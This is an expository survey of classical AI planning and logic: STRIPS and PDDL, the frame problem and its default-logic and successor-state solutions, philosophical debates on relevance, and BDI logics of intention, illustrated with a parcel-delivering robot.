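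The Isabelle proof establishes only that every well-formed action in PDDL, the later standard language for planning problems, is sound for the change of state that its own description defines. It does not establish that a robot carrying out the action will change the world in that way. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, a 2016 paper, shows that simple ways of abstracting a solvable real-world problem into a STRIPS-like language can produce a model with no solution, or one whose solutions are wrong for the original problem.

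### Planning after STRIPS

The frame assumption makes each step of a plan easy to compute, but finding the right steps remains hard. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, even when all the facts are plain atoms without variables. This puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With n atoms there may be 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them.

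Planning researchers created PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in 1998 for an international competition between planners. Its basic form keeps the STRIPS operator almost unchanged, with a precondition and a list of effects in which negated atoms replace the delete list. The lecture slides *Classical Planning Problems and PDDL* (2019) define a state in the usual way, as the set of all ground atoms (atoms without variables) that are true, with every other atom false. The full language also allows effects that depend on the state, so one operator for going to the other room can cover the robot with or without the parcel.

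A PDDL task normally comes in two files. The domain file contains the actions, and the problem file contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. Changing the parcel robot's goal requires editing only the problem file.

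## Default rules, successor state axioms and the question of relevance, 1980 to 2001

In STRIPS, the rule that facts persist is part of the program, not the logic. Around 1980, several researchers tried to state it in logic as a single rule for every action and fluent: a fact stays true unless something changes it. This is hard because nobody can list all the exceptions in advance.

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose the parcel robot has proved that the door is still open after it walks through, and then learns that the door has a spring. It should withdraw the conclusion, but the old proof stays valid, so the robot would have one proof that the door is open and another that it is shut. In a nonmonotonic logic, new premises can remove old conclusions. Three of these logics appeared in 1980, one by Raymond Reiter, one by McCarthy,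 and one by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. Philosophers had studied this kind of reasoning since at least the 1950s under the name "defeasible". John Pollock recounts in *Defeasible Reasoning* that AI researchers who did not know this literature rediscovered the idea because they were trying to solve the frame problem.

### Persistence as a default

A default in Reiter's logic has the form α : M β / γ. An agent that believes α may conclude γ, provided that β is consistent with the rest of what it believes. For the robot's door, Reiter's frame default would be:

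DoorOpen(s) : M DoorOpen(result(a, s)) / DoorOpen(result(a, s))

If the door is open in s, and its being open after action a is consistent with what the robot believes, the robot concludes that it will be open.

This definition is circular, because "the rest of what it believes" includes beliefs that come from the other defaults. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015), explains how Reiter made it precise. One guesses a set of sentences E, keeps only the defaults whose condition β is consistent with E, and derives everything that follows from the axioms and those defaults. If the result is E again, E is an extension, which is one coherent set of beliefs that the theory supports.

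A theory can have several extensions. In a well-known example, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and the defaults are that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. On a cautious definition of inference, a statement follows only if it is in every extension, so nothing follows about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

McCarthy's method, circumscription, works with a special predicate for exceptions. His persistence axiom is:

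T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, a, s) → T(f, result(a, s))

T(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s. AB(f, a, s) means that f is abnormal with respect to action a in s, that is, something about doing a in s stops f from being true. This one formula covers every fluent and every action, but using it requires a way to show that a given case is not abnormal. Circumscription provides one by assuming that there are no more abnormalities than the axioms require. A model is a complete description under which all the axioms are true. It is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A statement follows if it is true in every minimal model.

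### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), tried this out on a very short story. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Hanks and McDermott wrote four axioms, which apply to every situation s:

1. T(alive, S₀)
2. T(loaded, result(load, s))
3. T(loaded, s) → AB(alive, shoot, s) ∧ T(dead, result(shoot, s))
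4. T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, a, s) → T(f, result(a, s))

Let S₁ be the situation after loading, S₂ the situation after waiting, and S₃ the situation after shooting. Nothing of interest is supposed to happen during the wait, and no axiom gives waiting any effect, so the person should be dead in S₃.

We can build a minimal model with this ending by working forward from S₀. Nothing forces "alive" to be abnormal with respect to loading, so we can assume it is normal, and the person is alive in S₁. The gun is loaded in S₁ by axiom 2. We can assume both facts are normal with respect to waiting, so both are still true in S₂. Axiom 3 then makes "alive" abnormal with respect to shooting, and the person dies.

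One can also work backward from the end. Assume that "alive" is normal with respect to shooting in S₂. By axiom 3, the gun cannot be loaded in S₂, because a loaded gun would make "alive" abnormal. But the gun was loaded in S₁, so by axiom 4, "loaded" must have been abnormal with respect to waiting. The gun came unloaded during the wait, and the person survives.

| Situation | Working forward | Working backward |
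|---|---|---|
| S₀ | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead | alive |
| What is abnormal | "alive", when shooting | "loaded", when waiting |

Every model of this story has at least one abnormality. If there were none, the gun would stay loaded until S₂, and axiom 3 would then imply one. Both models in the table have exactly one, so both are minimal, because the only smaller set of abnormalities is the empty one. The unloading has no cause in the story, but it prevents the death, which would also be an abnormality, so the total is still one. Even choosing the model with the fewest abnormalities would leave a tie.

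Circumscription therefore supports only the conclusions that hold in both models. The person is alive and the gun loaded in S₁, the person is alive in S₂, and in S₃ the person is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result when they replaced circumscription with a default in Reiter's logic or with McDermott's own logic, and also when they represented time differently. They found this surprising because the theory has only one default. Two instances of that default conflict with each other, whereas the conflict in the Nixon example is between two different defaults. If the gun stays loaded, the person's death is abnormal, and if the person survives, the gun's unloading is abnormal.

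The parcel robot has the same problem if it pauses between picking up the parcel in A and setting off for B. Picking up corresponds to loading, and going to B while holding the parcel corresponds to the shot, since it ends the parcel's stay in A. The parcel arrives in B in one minimal model, but in the other the gripper lets go during the pause and the parcel stays in A. The robot therefore cannot prove that its plan will work, and an observer using the same logic cannot predict that it will.

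### Repairs to the default approach

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which abnormality comes as late as possible. This chronological minimality selects the expected story, because the shooting comes after the waiting. Hanks and McDermott thought it captured the simple idea that facts last until something ends them, but noted that it would fail if several years passed between the loading and the shot, since it would then be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. It also explains the past poorly. If the parcel is in A at noon and gone at five, the rule puts its removal at the last possible moment before five, for no good reason.

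Lifschitz proposed pointwise circumscription, which minimises abnormality one case at a time, in an order that the designer writes as a formula and that can put earlier cases first. Hanks and McDermott accepted that this solved a simple example of theirs but doubted that anyone learned much from it. Circumscription was supposed to be a general method that worked for any subject. Now the designer had to know which conclusions were right, find the preference that produced them, and encode it in a complicated axiom.

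Lifschitz later pointed out that the Yale example had not refuted Reiter's frame default, because Hanks and McDermott's default-logic version used a different theory, which kept the abnormality axioms and added a default that things are not abnormal. Reiter's default still allows the unwanted story if the effect of shooting is written as an ordinary implication, "if the gun is loaded, the person is dead after the shot", because anyone who assumes that the person survives can then infer that the gun was unloaded. This inference is blocked if the effect is written as a one-way rule that derives "the person is dead after the shot" from "the gun is loaded". The default then keeps the gun loaded, and the person dies in the only extension. Logic programs consist of such one-way rules, and the frame default eventually found its use there.

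### Successor state axioms

Other researchers gave up defaults and kept classical logic. A frame axiom states what a given action leaves unchanged. Andrew Haas in 1987, and then Schubert, instead used axioms that list the actions that could produce a given change, which Schubert called explanation closure axioms. If a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down or dropped it. A robot that has only walked must therefore still be holding whatever it held before. Schubert argued that people need such knowledge anyway. Someone who sees wet grass thinks at once of rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow, and hardly anything else.

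Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined such axioms with the effect axioms to get a single formula for each fluent. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, set out the derivation. For a fluent F, collect every condition under which an action a makes F true in situation s, and call the result P(a, s). Collect every condition under which it makes F false, and call that N(a, s). The effect axioms then reduce to two:

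(1) P(a, s) → F(result(a, s))

(2) N(a, s) → ¬F(result(a, s))

Next, assume that these lists are complete, so that F never changes in any other way:

(3) ¬F(s) ∧ F(result(a, s)) → P(a, s)

(4) F(s) ∧ ¬F(result(a, s)) → N(a, s)

The successor state axiom combines all four:

F(result(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

F is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action does not make it false. To prove this from left to right, suppose F is true afterwards. If it was false before, (3) gives P. If it was true before, N must be false, since otherwise (2) would make F false. From right to left, P gives F by (1). If F was already true and N is false, F stays true, because by (4) it could become false only if N were true. Deriving (1) to (4) from the single axiom also requires that P and N are never true together.

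The parcel's location changes only when the robot goes to the other room while holding it. If the action is one that the robot can perform, and go(x, y) always refers to two different rooms, the axiom for the parcel is:

ParcelIn(y, result(a, s)) ≡ ∃x [a = go(x, y) ∧ Holding(s)] ∨ (ParcelIn(y, s) ∧ ¬∃z [a = go(y, z) ∧ Holding(s)])

Suppose the parcel is in A and the robot goes there from B empty-handed. With y = A, the first part is false because the robot is holding nothing. The second part is true, because the parcel was in A and nobody carried it out. So the parcel is still in A, which is what the effect axioms alone could not establish. Whether the robot is holding the parcel, the condition that forced a second operator on STRIPS, is here part of the formula. The axioms for the gripper and the door are shorter:

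Holding(result(a, s)) ≡ a = pickup ∨ (Holding(s) ∧ a ≠ putdown)

DoorOpen(result(a, s)) ≡ DoorOpen(s)

The designer also writes one axiom per action giving the conditions under which the agent can perform it. The robot's world therefore needs seven axioms, four for the fluents and three for the actions, instead of up to 24 frame axioms. With 100 fluents and 100 actions, about 200 axioms replace up to 20,000, and they also cover the actions' effects. This count leaves out the statements that different action names refer to different actions, which the proofs also need. Written out in pairs, these would number 4,950 for 100 actions, but one general schema can cover them all. Brachman and Levesque also point out that the fluents' axioms do not become enormous, because the length of each grows only with the number of actions that affect its fluent, which is usually small.

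Schubert identified another advantage of explanation closure over defaults. Suppose dropping an object breaks it if it is fragile, and the robot drops a cup without knowing whether the cup is fragile. Explanation closure leaves open whether the cup broke, which is the sensible conclusion. Minimising change would imply that the cup is unbroken, and therefore that it was never fragile. Explanation closure also lets the robot reason from effect to cause. If the cup was whole before a single action and is broken after it, the robot can infer that someone dropped it.

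All this depends on the lists of causes being complete, as the STRIPS frame assumption did. A designer who forgets the spring on the door and writes DoorOpen(result(a, s)) ≡ DoorOpen(s) has stated that no action ever shuts it. Because the logic is monotonic, a robot that later learns about the spring cannot correct the error by adding the fact, and somebody has to rewrite the axiom. Brachman and Levesque add that every change must come from a known action, that actions must happen one at a time, and that their effects must be deterministic. Reiter called his method "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle. It was simple enough for other researchers to extend with axioms of the same form for what an agent knows and wants.

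### Writing the facts down and working them out

Successor state axioms shorten the description of a world, but a reasoner still has to work out from it which facts persist. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, the effort of specifying what actions leave unchanged, from the inferential frame problem, the effort of computing it.

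In Thielscher's example, a nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies. To prove that the drink killed her, a reasoner first has to prove that she was still alive after the pouring. The successor state axiom for "alive" makes this easy, but the reasoner has to apply it once for each action between the start of the story and the drink. To find the whole state of a world with 100 fluents after ten actions, it would apply the axioms 1,000 times, mostly to establish that a fluent had not changed.

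A reasoner with only one question to answer can avoid much of this work by using a method called regression. It replaces a statement about the situation after an action with the right-hand side of the successor state axiom, which refers only to the situation before. For example, the reasoner may need to know whether the parcel is in B after the plan go(B, A), pickup, go(A, B), putdown. Putting the parcel down does not move it, so the question becomes whether it was in B just before. The parcel was there if the robot was holding it when leaving A, or if it was in B already. The robot was holding it, because the previous action was pickup. The reasoner answers the question in three steps, without considering other fluents such as the colour of the walls.

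For an agent that needs the whole state, Thielscher looked at writing one axiom per action instead of one per fluent. Given a complete list of what is true at the start, a single use of such an axiom produces a complete list of what is true afterwards. With an incomplete list, the reasoner is back to checking fluents one by one. His answer, the fluent calculus, treats the whole state as a single term in which a variable can stand for everything unmentioned. If the robot is in B with an empty gripper, the state is:

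RobotIn(B) ∘ HandEmpty ∘ z

The symbol ∘ joins facts together, and z stands for whatever else is true. After the robot goes to A, the state is RobotIn(A) ∘ HandEmpty ∘ z. The reasoner copies z without examining the facts in it, much as STRIPS leaves unlisted facts in its database, but the step is a deduction in classical logic and does not require complete knowledge. Thielscher proved that his axioms are essentially equivalent to successor state axioms for deterministic actions with finitely many effects.

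### Indirect effects and hidden obstacles

Suppose there is a letter inside the parcel. When the robot carries the parcel to B, the letter goes too, although the description of carrying covers only the parcel. The ramification problem is how to account for such indirect effects without listing every one under every action. In Schubert's example, moving the bottom object in a stack also moves the top one, and inferring this may take any number of steps.

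A general law such as "whatever is inside the parcel is where the parcel is" does not solve this when combined with a rule that minimises change. After the parcel moves from A to B, the law is satisfied whether the letter moved with it or fell out and stayed in A. Each outcome involves one change besides the parcel's move, so the rule does not favour either, just as it did not favour the death over the unloading. One-way rules help here as well. If the designer writes "from the letter's being inside the parcel and the parcel's being in B, infer that the letter is in B", the rule cannot be used to infer that the letter fell out.

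Lifschitz credits this ability to handle indirect effects with giving the frame default its first important application. In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux noticed that rules in the programming language Prolog resemble Reiter's defaults. Prolog treats "not p" as true if it tries to prove p and fails, which is close to checking that nothing contradicts an assumption. Researchers later built answer set solvers, programs that compute sets of conclusions corresponding to Reiter's extensions. With these solvers, a programmer can write the frame default as an ordinary rule. For example, a wire keeps its value at the next moment if it has that value now and the program cannot derive that the value has changed.

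By 2001 a team had used such rules in the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space if several parts of its Reaction Control System failed. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and the programmers wrote separate rules for how the rest of the system responds. Whenever those rules implied that a wire's value had changed, the default for that wire no longer applied. With explanation closure, the programmers would have had to trace every such chain of effects in advance to list all the switches that could affect each wire. Lifschitz notes that extending explanation closure to indirect effects is not straightforward.

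The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition that must hold for an action to be possible or to succeed. Besides the preconditions in its STRIPS operator, picking up the parcel requires a charged battery and a parcel that is not glued to the floor, and one can extend the list indefinitely. McCarthy illustrated the problem with the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two. He imagined a solver who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, and then using a helicopter, since the puzzle rules out neither. When told the intended answer, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. One can add a premise to exclude each suggestion, but the solver can always make another.

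Reiter's precondition axioms deal with this by treating the designer's list as complete. Default reasoning fits more naturally, because it lets one assume that an action will work unless there is a known reason it will not. McCarthy doubted that probabilities could replace the default, because he did not think a situation as artificial as the puzzle has a probability, let alone that there is a conditional probability of a bridge given the puzzle.

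### Dennett's robots and the problem of relevance

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan judges that the problem "in its technical guise", meaning the representation problem that McCarthy and Hayes identified, is "more-or-less solved". He adds that a full solution must handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects, and considers the available methods adequate for research in logic-based AI. Philosophers who call the frame problem unsolved usually mean a broader problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a "non-magical" system can be sensitive to what is relevant in its present context.

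The best-known account of this wider problem is a story about three robots in Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). The first, R1, has a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has the information that the bomb is there but does not work out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, adding thousands of items to its list of implications to ignore.

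The formal solutions would help the first two robots. R1 needs a successor state axiom under which the bomb leaves the room if it is on the wagon and the robot pulls the wagon out. R1D1 needs regression, which would keep it from proving anything about walls or wheels unless somebody asked. But regression starts from a question, and somebody has to think to ask where the bomb will be. If the axiom for "the battery is intact" mentions nearby bombs, asking about the battery leads to the bomb, but only because the designer foresaw the danger and wrote it into the axiom. Dennett wanted to know how an agent copes when nobody has done this.

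Dennett denied that the frame problem was merely the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Suppose R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It would know that pulling the wagon has a 0.7864 chance of making the wheels squeak, that the room almost certainly contains no elephants, and that the bomb has a 0.997 chance of staying on the wagon. It would still have to pick out the fact about the bomb from all the others in time to act on it.

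Rules about relevance do not obviously help a system based on deduction. Dennett cited Marvin Minsky's argument that adding an axiom to a classical system can only increase what it can prove. An axiom stating that a conclusion is irrelevant leaves that conclusion provable and adds theorems about its irrelevance. Dennett thought nonmonotonic logics might improve on this, but he suspected that they were "cognitive wheels", designs that work well as technology but are as unlike anything in the brain as a wheel is unlike a leg. That would matter to someone explaining human thought, but not to the engineers who built the RCS Advisor.

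The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a more radical worry. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes his argument, working out the consequences of an action is like testing a scientific theory, in that anything one knows might turn out to matter, so no one could specify in advance which beliefs a robot should reconsider. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". What is relevant also depends on the task. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup is now easier to fill if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf under the cup is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard.

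Fodor also questioned the assumption that most facts survive most actions. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. One short axiom can cover all the particles, but the example shows that "most things stay the same" is true only for some choices of predicates, and logic does not determine which predicates to use. Schubert replied that Fodor seemed to want a proof that the right predicates exist and a procedure for finding them, whereas most AI researchers more practically choose predicates that work.

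Lormand (1990), in *Framing the frame problem*, argued that the problems Dennett and Fodor raised resemble AI's frame problem only superficially, and so give no reason to disparage the standard attempts to solve it. He also thought that slight variations on familiar AI techniques would easily solve the problems Dennett and Fodor raised. Steven Pinker, in *So how does the mind work*, objected to Fodor's comparison of common sense with science. He argued that scientific theories are the work of a whole community over millennia, while an ordinary person's common sense achieves much less, so a computational model of common sense has less to explain than Fodor supposed.

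McDermott similarly argued that people often fail to foresee the consequences of their own actions, so a robot that sometimes stops thinking too soon is no worse off than they are. This weakens any demand for a guarantee that the robot has considered everything. Fodor answered that even a limited search has to look in some places and not in others, and something has to determine which. Lormand and Pinker give good reasons not to blame the logicians for this problem, but a designer who wants a robot to work outside a fixed list of fluents still has to deal with it.

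### Dreyfus on skill

Fodor assumed that thinking consists of inferences over stored beliefs, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this assumption created the problem. In the 1970s Minsky had suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, along with the facts that normally matter in each. He called these descriptions "frames", a different use of the word from McCarthy and Hayes's. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objected that a program would first need to recognise that it was at a birthday party. To do that, it would have to pick out the relevant features of the scene, which would require another frame, and so on endlessly.

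Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus argued that experience changes how a situation looks to a skilled person instead of adding to a store of facts. A person who has learned their way around a city sees where to turn. Someone leaving a room responds to the possibility of going out and need not think about the door. If a response turns out badly, the person learns to distinguish between situations more finely. On this account, people have no list of beliefs to update after each action, so they don't have to work out which ones to examine.

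Dreyfus was more critical of systems that seemed to support his position. In 1986 Rodney Brooks described robots that consulted their sensors instead of keeping an internal model of the world that could go out of date. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that plays a video game by responding to roles, such as a block of ice close enough to kick, rather than to particular objects. Dreyfus held that both "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because their designers had decided in advance which features could ever matter, and neither system learned.

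The parcel robot with its five-line policy is in the same position. It has no beliefs to update, and if someone moves the parcel, it keeps looking. But its designer chose the few things it responds to, so it would deliver the parcel even if there were a bomb on it.

Dreyfus preferred a model of learning that the neuroscientist Walter Freeman based on experiments with rabbits. When a rabbit sniffs something, activity across its whole olfactory bulb settles into one of several stable patterns, called attractors. Each attractor reflects what smells of that kind have meant to the animal in the past, such as food or danger. Learning a new smell creates a new attractor and slightly changes all the others. Freeman held that the pattern corresponds to the significance of the smell and not to the smell itself, so the rabbit would not need a separate step to work out what was relevant.

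At best, this explains how familiar situations come to matter. People also deal with new situations, sometimes by noticing a connection between two subjects that had seemed unrelated. Dreyfus held that our familiarity with how things behave lets us step back in such cases and work out what is relevant, but, as Shanahan points out, he did not explain how.

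## Logics of belief, goal and intention, 1987 to 1998

A successor state axiom determines where the parcel will be after each action, but not whether the robot will keep trying to deliver it. If somebody locks the door just as the robot is about to carry the parcel from A to B, the robot might wait, put the parcel down, or do something else. All of these are consistent with its having wanted the parcel in B a minute ago. To predict which it will do, an observer has to know how firmly the robot is committed to its goal. Logicians took their account of this commitment from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

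### Why Bratman separated intention from desire

Some philosophers had tried to explain intention entirely in terms of beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, Donald Davidson's early view was that the phrase "with the intention of" redescribes an action by giving the agent's reason for it, and does not refer to any state of the agent. The reason consists of a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone who raises an arm with the intention of hailing a cab wants to hail one and believes that raising an arm will do it. An intention to fly home on Sunday might then also seem to be a combination of desires and beliefs.

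Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, started instead from intentions about the future and treated them as elements of partial plans. He had already observed in *Two Faces of Intention* that people occasionally settle on one of several options that their beliefs and desires make equally attractive, which is a difficulty for the reductive view. If the parcel robot had two equally good doors to choose from, choosing the left one would change what it did next, but need not change what it believed about the doors or how much it liked them.

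Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gave two reasons for agents to form intentions in advance. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it before the moment of action, and agents need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. His example is a plan to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan poses the problem of how to get from the hotel to the airport, and the solution has to fit with his other plans. He rules out the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab and a bus.

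For this to work, an intention must normally control what the agent does when the time comes, and the agent must tend not to reconsider it. Davidson had compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems desirable given one's present beliefs, which suggests that it lapses as soon as those beliefs change. Bratman thought the comparison misleading because it leaves out the effort of reconsidering. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might lead them to the concert, but the gain might not be worth the time and trouble. It can therefore be reasonable to act on an intention that one would reasonably have dropped after reconsidering it. People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider, so Bratman proposed judging their habits of reconsideration by how well, in the long run, those habits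 help them get what they rationally want.

To formalize intention, the logicians who followed Michael Bratman took three roles from his work. An intention gives the agent the problem of how to achieve it, rules out conflicting intentions, and leads the agent to track whether its attempts succeed.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the first influential formal account of intention. The abstract of *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) presents it as both a specification for artificial agents and an approximate theory of human action. They defined intention from belief, goals, time and action rather than adding an operator for it to the logic. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) calls this surprising because Bratman had argued against such a reduction.

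In this logic, a possible world is a single sequence of events that extends infinitely into the past and the future. An agent that is unsure what will happen has several such sequences accessible to it. BEL obeys the axioms K, D, 4 and 5, as in Hintikka's tradition. GOAL works the same way with its own accessibility relation and obeys K and D, so an agent cannot have both p and its negation as goals.

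Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the condition that connects the two relations. Under this condition, realism, every goal-accessible world is also belief-accessible. It follows that:

BEL p → GOAL p

If p is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, it is true in any selection from them. So if the robot believes that the walls of room A will be grey tomorrow, it also has grey walls as a goal. This is odd if GOAL means wanting, but less odd if it means "true in every future the agent has chosen from those it considers possible", since no agent can choose a future that it thinks will not happen. Creel and colleagues rename the operator CHOOSE, a change they consider logically insignificant.

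A goal in the everyday sense is something the agent means to bring about. Let ◇p mean that p is true now or at some later time, □p that p is true from now on, and LATER p that p is false now but will be true. An achievement goal is then:

A-GOAL p ≡ GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL ¬p

Grey walls do not qualify if the robot believes they are grey already. The parcel's being in B does qualify while the parcel is in A. To add commitment, Cohen and Levesque defined a persistent goal:

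P-GOAL p ≡ A-GOAL p ∧ BEFORE[(BEL p ∨ BEL □¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p)]

BEFORE[q, r] means that if r ever becomes true, q becomes true first. The agent will therefore not give up the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. Cohen and Levesque called such an agent fanatically committed. Their more general definition adds another condition under which the agent may drop the goal. Meyer and colleagues show why this is needed with the example of a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the wall. When somebody else opens the door, the student abandons the climb, although he or she has neither achieved it nor found it to be impossible.

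Intention requires the agent to believe that it will do the thing itself. In the simplified form that Meyer and colleagues give, where e stands for one of the agent's own actions, this is:

INTEND p ≡ P-GOAL p ∧ BEL ◇∃e HAPPENS(e; p?)

The last part means that at some point the agent will perform an action after which p is true. If the robot is committed to the parcel being in B but expects a porter to take it there, it has a persistent goal but no intention.

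The original definition is stricter. The agent must be committed to bringing p about just after believing that it is about to do so, and the action it performs must be one that it accepted might have that result. This handles a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a man sets out to kill his uncle, becomes so agitated on the drive that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The uncle is dead, but not in the way the nephew intended, because the nephew did not expect that swerve to kill him. (Other researchers later defined intention in terms of causes instead of expectations.)

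Munindar Singh published three objections in 1992, which Creel and colleagues recount. Cohen and Levesque had proved that an agent's persistent goal p will come about if the agent is never wrong in believing p, does not come to believe p impossible before dropping the goal, and does not keep the goal forever. But none of these conditions requires the agent to do anything. A robot could meet them by standing still, and the theorem would still imply that the parcel reaches B.

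Singh also showed that an agent in this logic cannot intentionally perform the same type of action twice in a row. An agent that intends an action has a persistent goal of having done it, and it can have that goal only if it believes it has not done the action. A robot that has just gone through the door believes that it has, so it cannot intend to go straight back if both trips count as the same type of action. Singh's last objection was that the logic requires an agent with two intentions to know in advance exactly how to interleave the steps of both.

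Creel and colleagues repaired the definitions by having an intention include both an action and its expected outcome. The robot can then intend to go through the door twice, because it expects to end up in a different room each time. A lumberjack can intend each stroke of the axe because each should make a deeper cut than the last. They also distinguished a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes it is now carrying out a plan that will work. An agent can hold several weak intentions without knowing how to interleave them. They also assumed that an agent eventually acts on its commitments, which answers the objection about the robot that stands still.

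### Rao and Georgeff's time trees

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, followed Bratman more closely. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff 1991) gave intention its own operator and accessibility relation, making it as basic as belief and goals. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. The paper's GOAL operator covers the desires an agent has chosen to pursue, which must be consistent with each other, although desires in general need not be.

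They also made each possible world a time tree, with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. Branches within a world represent what the agent could do, and the differences between worlds represent what it doesn't know. Suppose the robot is in A with the parcel and cannot tell whether the door is locked. Two worlds are belief-accessible, one with the door locked and one with it unlocked, and each contains one branch for trying the door and another for staying in A.

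*BDI Agents*, a later paper by Rao and Georgeff, derived this picture from the decision trees of decision theory. In a decision tree, the agent chooses at some nodes and chance decides at others. The paper made a separate copy of the tree for each outcome of chance, so that each copy contained only choices, and treated each copy as a possible world. The probabilities of the copies go into the belief relation and the payoffs of their paths into the desire relation. The intention relation keeps only the best paths. The paper then replaced the probabilities and payoffs with yes-or-no values, so that an agent either believes a statement or doesn't.

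Two operators describe the branches. If ψ is a statement about a single path through the tree, then:

- optional(ψ) is true at a moment if ψ is true on at least one path from that moment;
- inevitable(ψ) is true if ψ is true on every path from that moment.

In the unlocked world, optional(◇ParcelIn(B)) is true because the robot can carry the parcel through the door. But inevitable(◇ParcelIn(B)) is false if the robot can also stay in A forever. Actions can fail too, and a failed bank robbery, for example, has different consequences from both a successful one and no robbery at all. The formula succeeded(e) means that e has just succeeded, failed(e) that someone has just tried it without success, and done(e) that either has happened.

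BEL, GOAL and INTEND have the usual possible-worlds semantics, and the sub-world condition connects them. Each world is a tree of possible futures, and a sub-world is that tree with some branches removed and everything else unchanged. Every belief-accessible world must have at least one goal-accessible sub-world, and every goal-accessible world must have at least one intention-accessible sub-world. An agent therefore moves from belief to intention by pruning the tree, first to the futures it wants and then to those it has committed to attempting.

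This reverses the connection between belief and goals in Cohen and Levesque's logic. Suppose optional(◇ParcelIn(B)) is true in every goal-accessible world. Every belief-accessible world has a goal-accessible sub-world, which contains a path on which the parcel reaches B. That path is also in the belief-accessible world, so the robot believes that it has a way to get the parcel to B. The argument does not work for "inevitable", because cutting off every branch where the robot stays in A makes delivery inevitable in the sub-world but not in the belief-accessible world. A robot can therefore intend that delivery be inevitable while believing only that it is possible.

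The difference matters in a puzzle that McDermott published in 1982. Someone intends to rescue a girl called Little Nell from mortal danger. Confident of success, he concludes that she will be safe and drops the intention as unnecessary. If he believes in only one future, and she is safe in it, this reasoning is hard to block. Meyer and colleagues explain that in a branching-time logic the rescuer believes that she is safe on some path, but there are others on which she is not, so he still has a reason to act.

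### The eight axioms

The basic system of Rao and Georgeff uses K, D, 4 and 5 for belief and K and D for goals and intentions, with necessitation for all three. They added eight axioms, AI1 to AI8:

- AI1: an agent that has an option as a goal believes that it has the option.
- AI2: an agent that intends an option also has it as a goal.
- AI3: an agent that intends to do a single basic action now does it, though the attempt may fail.
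- AI4: an agent that intends something believes that it intends it.
- AI5: an agent that has a goal believes that it has it.
- AI6: an agent that intends something has intending it as a goal.
- AI7: when a basic action has occurred, the agent believes that it has, but may not know whether it succeeded.
- AI8: an agent gives up every intention sooner or later, whatever happens.

AI1 and AI2 follow from the sub-world condition. They apply to statements about what is optional, for the reason given above. Meyer and colleagues find AI3 rather strict, since an agent might sensibly postpone what it intends to do.

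AI8 stops the agent from procrastinating forever, but it cannot apply to every statement. By necessitation, the robot always intends that the parcel be either in A or not in A, since this is a theorem, but AI8 would require it to give up that intention. The logic is therefore inconsistent unless AI8 is restricted. Rao and Georgeff suggested restricting it to statements about actions, so as to allow intentions to keep something as it is.

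### What happens when the door locks

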